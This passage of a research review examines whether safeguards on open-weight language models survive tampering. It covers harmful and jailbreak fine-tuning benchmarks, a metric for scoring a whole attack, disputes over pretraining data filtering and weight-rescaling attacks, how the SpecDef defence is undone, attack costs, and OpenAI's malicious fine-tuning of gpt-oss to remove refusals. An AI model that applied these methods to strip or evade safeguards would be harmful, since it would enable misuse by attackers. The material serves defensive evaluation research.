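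A judge model called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to the person asking. To check for damage, the researchers used 600 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests and averaged the four accuracies.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made practically no difference.

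The count of 72 out of 72 is a little less decisive than it sounds, because the smallest increase was only 0.022, which is too small to call a broken safeguard. These results from individual runs show the range better. The table describes the highest learning rate wherever the study does.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness after attack | Capability at release | Capability after attack |
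|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | not stated | 0.241 (peak 0.363) | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | not stated | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine produced a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the one the defender had released. CTRAP was supposed to make harmful training destroy the model, but the model lost only about seven points of capability. Qwen3 defended with VAA came closer to self-destruction, although VAA is an anchoring defence. By the end of the attacker's training, the model's capability had fallen to roughly the level of guessing.

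VAA on Zephyr is the real exception. Its harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the defended model scored 0.425 on the capability questions before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, so the defence itself had made the model much less useful. VAA also did far worse on other models, so a developer who had tested it only on Zephyr could have reported in good faith that the safeguard was durable.

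Surprisingly for a study about longer training, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data in most of the defended runs, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. The defences hardly delayed the attack in those runs, so a test of ordinary length with plainly harmful data would have been enough. The two extra passes were needed to show that resistance didn't last in the remaining runs.

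The experiment has several limits. Each run used one random seed, and the RepNoise and TAR results show how much the seed can matter, though here an unlucky seed would more likely hide a successful attack than produce a false one. All the attacks used one dataset, and the later passes repeated the same examples, so the study varied the length of training but not the amount of harmful material. Zloczower and colleagues tested none of the defences that scramble representations, such as RepNoise. They also adapted SAM-unlearning from removing biology knowledge to preventing harmful answers, so its result may not apply to the original method. The longest attacks ran for three passes, so they don't know whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer one.

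### Changing the attack as well as its length

An attacker can also change the kind of training. *TamperBench*, which first appeared in February 2026, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For nearly every pairing of attack and model, an automated search tried 40 configurations. The researchers then kept the most harmful result for which the model's score fell by no more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question.

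That limit on lost capability changes the results. When the researchers dropped it and looked only for harmfulness, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. The resulting model complied with harmful requests but would have been little help with them. The limit is approximate, though, because the February version measured capability on 140 questions. For a model that scores 45%, that gives a standard error of about four percentage points.

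The strongest attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, in which the training data pairs harmful requests with wording typical of jailbreak prompts. The model learns to comply whenever it sees that wording. Among the harmful fine-tuning attacks, the variant that sets the model's helpfulness against its refusals produced the highest average StrongREJECT score on 14 of the 21 models.

| Attack | Average harmfulness |
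|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, hidden trigger | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, change of style | 0.76 |

The differences are small, so a tester who had tried only LoRA would have come close to the right answer for the average model. Searching for embeddings was much less effective on the models with seven or eight billion parameters, but the researchers didn't tune that attack because each attempt took seven or eight times as much computing. Fine-tuning on harmless text also weakened safeguards, with little loss of capability.

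All the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90 under their worst attack. In a smaller search, Llama-3-70B reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.88, so these larger models were no harder to tamper with. The researchers did not attack any defended models of that size. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that nobody has yet demonstrated tamper-resistant training at the scale of the most capable models.

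Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that their developers had published with a defence. One used CRL (contrastive representation learning), which groups the model's representations of harmful requests together so that it can't respond to them in detail. CRL reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, a useful improvement for honest users, but after malicious attacks average harmfulness was 0.85, the same as for the undefended model. Another, TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

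CRL fared better in the February version of the study than in the current one. The February version, which calls the method Triplet, described it as possibly the most robust and best at preserving capability. Its jailbreak-tuning attacks hid a little harmful data among harmless examples, as someone would do to get past a company's filters. The current version no longer hides the harmful data, because an attacker with the weights has no filter to get past. The stronger attacks probably explain much of why CRL lost its advantage.

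The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models, which gave 21 more defended models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, average harmfulness with Booster, CRL, SDD and a method that trains selected safety neurons was within 0.04 of the undefended average. Two other defences cut MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama models to between 7% and 9% and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more. The researchers mostly used the settings from each defence's original paper, so better tuning might have helped.

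They tested this possibility for Booster and a simplified TAR by searching for the defence settings that best resisted a weak attack of at most 64 steps on data that was 98% harmless. On Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster this way lowered harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 for every version of both defences.

Scores from these studies are hard to compare, even when both use StrongREJECT. *TamperBench*'s main results come from a general-purpose model that follows a scoring guide, while Zloczower and colleagues used a small model trained to imitate such scores. The choice of judge matters most for TAR. With the small judge, TAR's average score under malicious attack was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model, which looks like substantial protection. The TAR model refused more often after tampering (38%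 of requests, against 10%), so poor writing does not explain all of the apparent protection.

### Scoring the whole attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a single number for how a model holds up throughout an attack. At each step t, they multiply its safety by its capability. Safety is one minus its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They then add up the products over an attack of T steps:

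TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt.

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. The published values are scaled as if the attack had a length of 1, so the maximum possible value is 1. Dahlgren and Muhamed measured the model every 100 steps, up to step 500.

Multiplying safety and capability before averaging prevents a model from getting credit for being safe at one time and useful at another. Suppose a model has safety 0.8 and capability 0.2 in the first half of an attack, and the reverse in the second. Both average 0.5, so multiplying the averages would give 0.25. But the product at every moment is 0.16, so the model scores 0.16.

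Measuring models throughout training is useful because they did not decline steadily, and some briefly recovered. It also shows how long each model lasted. If one fails at step 50 and another at step 400, they would score the same in a test at step 500.

In a comparison of eleven models, Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special tamper defence, came first with 0.358. The TAR model came last, whether its score is the 0.145 in the paper's ranking or the 0.161 in its discussion. Llama 3 with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. Dahlgren and Muhamed count this as a success for the defence, but changing one routine training setting moved the Llama 3.1 score by 0.022, more than four times the gap between the two models.

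The TAR result exposes a flaw in Dahlgren and Muhamed's definition of safety. TAR's average safety was 0.917, which corresponds to about 8% accuracy on WMDP-Bio, far below chance. The model was therefore probably failing to give valid answers, and the measure counts each failure as safety. Neither component of the total measures quite what its name suggests, but TAR's capability of 0.144 pulled its total down, so the ranking was still sensible.

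A deeper problem is that TRI averages over time. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses would get a good score on a 500-step test, even though an attacker who trained for all 500 steps would end up with a harmful model. TRI is a reasonable way to compare how long defences delay an attack, but it can't support a claim about the worst case.

### The attacker chooses the budget last

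*TamperBench*'s tuning experiment shows how much the attacker gains by choosing an attack after the defender releases the weights. When the defender knew the attack in advance, Booster could be tuned to look excellent on one model, but it failed once the attacker could choose again.

This can be put in terms of the worst case from the first section. Let A_b be all the changes an attacker can make with a budget of b, and count only those that leave the model's capability above some minimum c. The worst result at that budget is

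H*(b) = max over a in A_b of H(a(θ)).

An attacker with a larger budget b can still run any attack that fits within a smaller one, so H* never falls as b grows. An attack that succeeds in 500 steps therefore counts against the defence at every larger budget, but a failure at 500 steps does not rule out success at 5,000.

Harmfulness can fall during a single training run, as it did for VAA on Qwen3, but an attacker can save copies of the model during training and keep the best one. A tester should do the same and report the most harmful copy that is still capable, not just the last one.

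A credible test therefore has to report how harmfulness changes with the attacker's training budget, up to a budget that real attackers would find expensive. Zloczower and colleagues used a learning rate that started near zero and rose gradually on a schedule planned for all 3,375 steps. They took their step-100 measurement early in this long attack, and an attack planned for 100 steps would probably have got further. Early measurements from a single long run like this overstate how much training an attacker needs, so testers have to run a separate attack planned for each budget.

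The test also needs an undefended model that has gone through the same attack. Without it, a reader could mistake the final scores of about 0.52 on Llama-3.1 for moderate protection. Also, if the attack can't make even the undefended model harmful, its failure against a defended one isn't evidence that the defence works.

Evaluations should report the model's capability at every point on the curve, including before the attack begins. The starting value shows how much capability honest users lose to the defence, and the later values show whether the attacker ends up with a useful model. Multiple-choice accuracy alone can fail to reveal the damage, as TAR's results on written mathematics showed.

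These tests require a great deal of access. Zloczower and colleagues ran 96 attacks, including those on undefended models, and evaluated 2,016 saved copies. Repeating *TamperBench*'s search on a single model takes 320 fine-tuning runs, with 40 configurations for each of eight fine-tuning attacks. A tester would need the same control over training as in the RepNoise and TAR retests, and would also have to keep the intermediate copies. For a private model, the tester would also have to get the version from before the safeguard, which even a full copy of the finished weights does not include.

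## Filtered pretraining data and the dispute over how much it protects

Most of the defences so far start from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. Data filtering removes that material before pretraining, so an attacker has to teach the model something new instead of restoring suppressed knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reported that filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the interpretation of this result, arguing that much of the resistance comes from how the weights happen to be scaled, which an attacker can change with almost no effort.

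### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in two stages so that it would need little enough computing to run on hundreds of millions of documents. They first used a language model to extract characteristic terms from 24,453 biology documents. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms and kept the ones with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. They ran a small classifier on the rest and removed the documents it scored as hazardous. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

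The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document the word search flags. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with higher-quality text. This discards a lot of harmless biology text but lets little hazardous text through.

The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. All had the same architecture, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model shows what an attacker would have had without the safeguard, a much cleaner comparison than most unlearning studies offer. The models are weak by current standards, though, because the researchers trained only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio.

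They also found that WMDP-Bio is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on this version. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

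### What the filtered models withstood

The main attack trained each model on 305 million tokens of biology papers. The researchers ran it four times per model, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA. For comparison, they also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, the method labeled RR in the earlier table of unlearning results. The filtered models resisted the attack for more than ten times as many training steps as any of the others.

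The filtered models also withstood fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, a test that most unlearned models fail. Their biology scores did not change, while the same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking. This would be expected if the filtered models had never learned the knowledge, whereas the high recovery rates after unlearning suggest that unlearning only hid it.

The published curves show only the average and spread of the four attacks' results, which can hide the most successful attack, as with TAR. Attacks on the models' activations also raised the models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far. These attacks failed when the models could not compare the options, so the researchers suspect that they taught the models test-taking tricks rather than biology. The researchers also think that other attacks would probably do better.

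The researchers tried to strengthen the filter by having a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and adding the results to the training data. They hoped this would make the hazardous material harder to teach to the model than if it had only been filtered out. The change made little difference to the attacks, and the false papers often raised WMDP-Bio scores, perhaps because they familiarised the model with the subject.

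### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

A model trained without data on a subject can still use information about it that appears in the prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had left their reading comprehension intact, so a search tool or a folder of documents could supply the information missing from their training data.

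Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking often failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. But when the attacker fine-tuned a model and also supplied the abstract, no combination of defences stopped the attack.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants from the model. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model's help. That is less reassuring if the attacker needs help understanding the paper or combining it with others, which a test can't measure if the answer is in the paper's abstract.

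Filtering also seems to work better against factual knowledge than against attitudes. When other groups removed toxic text from pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge, so removing examples of such behaviour doesn't prevent it. A laboratory technique appears in few documents, and a model trained without them has little information from which to work it out.

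### Rescaling a model without changing its answers

The challenge by Rosati and colleagues starts from a redundancy in how language models store their weights. Each attention layer calculates how strongly one token should draw on another. It multiplies the activations by one set of weights, W_Q, to get "queries" and by another, W_K, to get "keys", and then takes the dot product of a query and a key. If someone multiplies all the query weights by a number c and divides all the key weights by it, the two changes cancel:

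(cW_Q x) · (W_K y / c) = (W_Q x) · (W_K y).

The rescaling leaves every answer the same apart from rounding. But training updates the two sets of weights separately, so the rescaling changes how far each training step moves the model.

A model with just two weights shows why. Let its output be the product qk, let the target be 1, and let the loss be ½(qk − 1)². The gradient for q is proportional to k, and the gradient for k is proportional to q. One small step of size η therefore changes the output by about

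η(1 − qk)(q² + k²).

If q = k = 0.1, the output is 0.01 and q² + k² is 0.02. Multiplying q by 8 and dividing k by 8 gives 0.8 and 0.0125, which leaves the output at 0.01 but raises q² + k² to about 0.64, so the first step goes about 32 times as far. With η = 0.1, one step moves the output from 0.01 to about 0.012 in the original model and to about 0.073 in the rescaled model.

In this small model, any imbalance between q and k speeds up training, because for a fixed product qk, the sum q² + k² is smallest when q and k are equal. Attention layers in real models are less symmetrical, and the models in the experiment learned faster when rescaled one way and more slowly when rescaled the other.

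An attacker can get this effect without rescaling the weights. Under plain gradient descent, training the rescaled model is exactly the same as training the original with the query step size divided by c² and the key step size multiplied by c². In the example, dividing one step size by 64 and multiplying the other by 64 gives the same factor of 32. A remote user could therefore reproduce the attack without downloading the model if the service let them set separate step sizes for the query and key weights. If the service trained only other parts of the model, rescaling the frozen query and key weights would make no difference. The proof covers only plain gradient descent, and the optimisers that most people use for fine-tuning need a separate analysis.

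### Results after 293 updates

Rosati and colleagues tried this on the unfiltered and the most strictly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They set aside 100 WMDP-Bio questions and trained on the other 1,173 for one pass, or 293 updates. They ran each condition three times, changing only the order of the questions. The last column gives the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

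| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Without rescaling, the filtered model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy, as *Deep Ignorance* would predict. Rescaling removed all of this disadvantage on the training questions and a little over half of it on the held-out ones. The last row also counts against the original finding. A model trained on all the hazardous text looked slightly more resistant than the filtered one, only because the researchers had rescaled its weights.

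An earlier result supports the same conclusion. In their February 2026 retest of published defences, Rosati and colleagues trained the strictly filtered model on WMDP-Bio questions. At the largest step size they used, it passed 60% accuracy on held-out questions after about 130 steps. At about a third of that step size, it was still at 48% after 510 steps, but averaging the gradient over more examples got it past 60% in about 200 steps. They took this as a sign that the filtered model's gradients may be unusually noisy, which would make it another case of the obfuscated gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described in 2018.

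### How much of the original finding survives

In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the *Deep Ignorance* results "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". The experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, mainly because the table compares a filtered model rescaled to learn faster with an unfiltered model at its original scaling. An attacker would use the best scaling for whichever model they had, so the benefit of filtering is the difference between the two models when both are scaled to learn as fast as possible. If rescaling also sped up the unfiltered model, the gap between them would open again.

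The choice of training data matters too. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers, while the newer experiments trained on questions from the benchmark itself. High accuracy on questions the model has just seen may only reflect memorization, so the held-out column is better evidence, but it is also hard to interpret. Other models could answer about a third of the WMDP-Bio questions from the options alone. A model that had learned every such shortcut but knew no biology would get that third right and guess a quarter of the rest correctly, scoring about 49%, compared with 54% for the rescaled filtered model.

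With 100 held-out questions, sampling error alone is about five percentage points, and all three runs used the same 100. The remaining six-point gap between the rescaled filtered model and the unfiltered one could be due to filtering or chance. The attack also used only 293 updates on short questions, while the original used about 10,000 on long passages of scientific text. It shows that the filtered model can quickly gain accuracy on a multiple-choice test, but not that it can learn laboratory knowledge as quickly as the unfiltered model can use what it already has.

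Still, the original claim is now somewhat weaker. The figure of 10,000 steps comes from four attacks that left the weights at their released scale. In a different attack, changing that scale, which takes almost no effort, raised the filtered model's held-out accuracy by about nine points. 10,000 steps is not a safe estimate of what an informed attacker would need until someone repeats the long attack on biology papers with each model's weights at the scale where it learns fastest. The paper's discussion section is closer to this position than its introduction. It treats the result as a limit on what removing information can guarantee and acknowledges that filtering may still be useful.

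### Why missing information doesn't guarantee slow learning

The theoretical part of the paper is better supported. It addresses an idea found in much of the work on unlearning and filtering, that if a model contains no information about a subject, an attacker should need a long time to train it on that subject. Deeb and Roger formalize the absence of information as zero mutual information between the weights and the answers. Rosati and colleagues prove that meeting this condition does not guarantee that training will take a long time.

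Suppose a developer measures the information left in a model and uses that measurement alone to promise that an attack will take at least B steps. Rescaling doesn't change the measurement, because anyone can reverse it and get the original weights back. The promise therefore has to hold for every rescaled version of the model, including the one that learns fastest:

B ≤ min over c of (steps needed to attack the model rescaled by c).

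This alone would still allow a useful promise if every version learned slowly, but a second example shows that this isn't true in general. Suppose the input x is either −1 or +1, the right answer is x itself, and the model outputs ax. At release, a = 0, so the model outputs 0 for every input and its output contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step of size 1 sets a to 1, which makes the model right every time. Since a model with zero information can need only one step, no promise based only on information can exceed one step for all models.

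The model in this example learns so fast because it lacks only the final connection. A filtered language model is partly in the same position. It was trained on a great deal of chemistry and ordinary biology, so it may need to learn little more to acquire the hazardous material.

The researchers also tried rescaling on a very small language model in which they had used unlearning to suppress two news topics. Relearning the topics took 280 steps before rescaling and 25 after, although rescaling left the model's outputs exactly the same. They made this comparison with only one random seed.

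The theorem describes how fast a model learns from the attacker's data, and it assumes that the attacker has that data. In the example, a single labelled input reveals the whole rule. Thousands of unrelated facts follow no such rule, and scaling the weights cannot supply a fact that is in neither the model nor the attacker's documents. So Deeb and Roger's split between facts used for retraining and facts used for testing is still important, because it measures whether the attacker has to supply the knowledge.

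### Slowing training on purpose

If the scale of the weights affects how fast a model learns, a developer could choose a scale that makes training fail. SpecDef, the defence from Rosati and colleagues' February paper, does this. In the two-weight model, setting q = 100 and k = 0.0001 again gives an output of 0.01, but q² + k² is now about 10,000. A step of size 0.1 then takes the output from 0.01 to about 990, when the target is 1. The attacker has to take far smaller steps or the model breaks down.

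The step size is generally limited by the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the gradient changes as the weights move. If L is the largest curvature, the usual safe step size is about 1/L. SpecDef raises L by multiplying the largest singular values in a few layers by a huge factor. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its largest singular value is the greatest of these stretches. SpecDef then adds a layer after each modified one to shrink the result back. The model's answers stay the same, but safe steps become so small that training achieves nothing.

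SpecDef worked very well against ordinary fine-tuning. With a multiplier of 10,000, an unlearned Llama model broke down within about 10 to 20 training steps at every step size tested, whereas the same model without SpecDef regained its WMDP-Bio accuracy in about 25 to 120 steps. SpecDef hardly changed the model's scores on general tests. Three more sophisticated optimisers, which adjust their steps to the curvature or the shape of the weight matrices, could not overcome a large enough multiplier. However, SpecDef also blocks legitimate fine-tuning.

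To undo SpecDef, an informed attacker splits each defended layer into k layers that multiply together to give the original, and shares the stretch equally among them. If the largest singular value was M, each new layer has only

M^(1/k).

An attacker can split a multiplier of a million across three layers, leaving 100 in each. Replacing each of n defended layers with at most k layers adds at most (k − 1)n layers, so the attacker's work grows much more slowly than the defender's multiplier. In the most thorough test, the researchers defended every layer of a small model. Undoing the strongest version took about ten times as many parameters, but each training step took less than three times as long. The same attack works on similar defences, under assumptions that most current architectures meet.

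An evaluator could pass SpecDef by mistake. A tester who could choose the data, the step size and the optimiser, but could not change the model's architecture, would see every attack fail. The successful attack requires inserting layers, which anyone with a copy of the weights can do. Control over step sizes is enough to reproduce the query-key rescaling, so the two papers call for different kinds of access.

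### What an attack costs, and the most a safeguard could cost to remove

Steps and tokens matter to an attacker mainly because they cost money. One informal estimate is that the 10,000-step attack on *Deep Ignorance* costs about $200. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and 34 chip-hours at $5 each would cost $170. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the 17 hours as covering all four attacks, which makes the cost of each about $50.

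A rough calculation supports the lower figure. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume for their own models, this would take ten or eleven chip-hours and cost a little over $40. An attacker who had to search for good settings would pay more, but 40 full-length attempts at $50 each would cost only $2,000. O'Brien and colleagues themselves write that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount", since anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

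Other tests have also found that a little further training can reverse filtering. Maiwald and colleagues trained models that predict protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the data. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins brought the filtered models to the level of the unfiltered ones, and cost less than $80 for the largest, which had three billion parameters. In the medical experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, a one-billion-parameter model with filtering as its only protection needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model. This figure doesn't contradict the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because measured resistance depends strongly on what counts as recovery, and matching another model's predictions may take much less training than learning to answer hard questions.

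The cost of training an equivalent model from scratch also limits how expensive any safeguard can make an attack, since nobody would pay more than that to repair a filtered model. By the same arithmetic as above, training a *Deep Ignorance* model costs about $75,000, so even a perfect safeguard could make the attack at most about 1,800 times as expensive as it is now. The real limit is probably lower, because the attacker needs only the dangerous subject, not everything else the model learned. If someone else has already released an unfiltered model of similar ability, the attacker can download that instead.

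This limit also falls over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that each year hardware delivers about 1.4 times as much performance per dollar and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. If both trends continued, training costs would fall by a factor of about 4.2 a year, and the $75,000 model would cost about $1,000 to train after three years. With the hardware trend alone, it would still cost about $27,000. Progress in algorithms is irregular, so the faster rate is much less certain. If it holds, safeguards on small models can only delay attackers, however good the safeguards are. Larger models cost far more to train, so safeguards on them could be more useful if resistance to tampering grows with model size.

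These sums exclude the cost of training data, and filtering may help most by forcing attackers to obtain that data themselves. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and tests. They expect that a good collection of truly hazardous documents could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert time. For proteins this obstacle hardly exists, because most of the relevant sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data as well as to the models. Restoring the missing knowledge to a filtered model would then be harder because the attacker could not get the documents, even if training on them took only a few hours.

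## OpenAI's attack on its own gpt-oss models before release

A developer's own staff already have its model's full weights, so they can test attacks that require them without giving the weights to anyone else. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b for anyone to download in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the attack, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They argue that developers of open models usually report how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker would modify the model first.

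### Removing refusals, then adding skill

The researchers imitated an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed that this attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. The assumption matters because the attacker's budget is fairly close to the cost of training such a model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $10.5 million at the $5 an hour used for *Deep Ignorance* above.

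Most of the attack used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The researchers trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with the same system that trains OpenAI's reasoning models.

OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests by rewarding it for complying with them. It then refused almost none of them and kept its general ability.

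Their second aim was to make the model as capable as possible in a dangerous field, with one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They trained the biology version to search the web while it reasoned, using public question sets, in-house material made with specialists, and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill where early versions trailed human experts most. They gave the cybersecurity version a command line, a browser and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles solved by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

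### What the attack achieved

The researchers compared the biology version with human experts and with a non-refusing version of OpenAI's closed model o3. The table shows the results on four biology tests.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above | Lower |
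| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Lower |

The released model scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer, so much of the fine-tuned model's gain there came from removing refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with web browsing. But OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's wider assessment ranks the fine-tuned model below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

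The cybersecurity training achieved little. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Browsing didn't help much either, since the model didn't try to browse in 74% of its runs and found something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or stopping too soon.

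Wallace and colleagues also estimated what an attacker could gain by letting the model try again and again. They fitted the formula

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success in one attempt. With α = 1, the attempts are independent and this is the formula used earlier for repeated fine-tuning runs. With a smaller α, repetition helps less, because a model that fails once tends to fail again for the same reason. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on the professional set. That may be affordable for someone searching public source code for flaws, but an intruder who needs to stay unnoticed on a live system would probably be caught first.

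OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet after training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. Casper and colleagues take this as a case of ineffective filtering and suggest that the details of the filter matter. The result is weaker evidence in the dispute over data filtering than that from *Deep Ignorance*, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their filtering.

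### A capability ceiling and a resistance claim

The attack completely defeated the model's refusals, and OpenAI released the model anyway. This was consistent with the purpose of the study, which was to estimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become. The researchers did not claim that its safeguards would survive.

Claims of resistance and claims of a capability ceiling both set a limit τ on the model's hazardous ability after an attack, as in the inequality from the first section. In a claim of resistance, τ is close to the released model's score, so any attack that raises the score substantially refutes the claim. A capability ceiling instead sets τ at the level where the developer considers a model too dangerous to release, regardless of its starting score.

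Suppose that level is 60 on some test. A model that rises from 0 to 45 under attack has lost its safeguard but is still below 60. Another model might reach 90 without its safeguard and 70 with it. That safeguard helps, but the model is still too dangerous to release.

A ceiling on how much harm a model could enable can justify its release. If even the most dangerous version anyone can make gives little real help with causing a catastrophe, such as by building a biological weapon, it matters much less that the model's refusals are easy to remove. This argument covers only the harms the developer measured. An uncensored gpt-oss could still write fraudulent emails or hate speech.

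Testing can't prove that a safeguard will resist every attack or that a model couldn't be made more dangerous, so "worst case" here means the worst case OpenAI managed to produce. This limitation matters more the closer that result is to the danger threshold. In August 2025, the gap seems to have been large in cybersecurity, but it was smaller in biology. METR (2025), the account by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes o3 as close to OpenAI's threshold, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests.

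### From scores to a release decision

OpenAI's threshold is the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

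OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already download. It compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese companies. On most biology tests, at least one of them matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss. The fine-tuned version was generally the most capable, and both versions of gpt-oss were clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench. But OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other three models, so the comparison probably exaggerates the fine-tuned version's lead. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the added risk was small.

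This second argument is risky to use alone, because each new open model might be only slightly more capable than the last, and a series of them could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking important. Wallace and colleagues make this point and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well.

The argument from absolute capability will also fail eventually, because it justifies doing without tamper resistance only while a model is too weak to be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues, and that developers will then need other protections, such as ways to prevent fine-tuning for certain tasks.

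OpenAI later applied the same result to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of content-classification models it fine-tuned from gpt-oss. It reasoned that the earlier worst case still held because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. That seems fair, since anyone could have fine-tuned gpt-oss in a similar way, and a worst-case estimate should already allow for that.

### What the outside reviewers saw and changed

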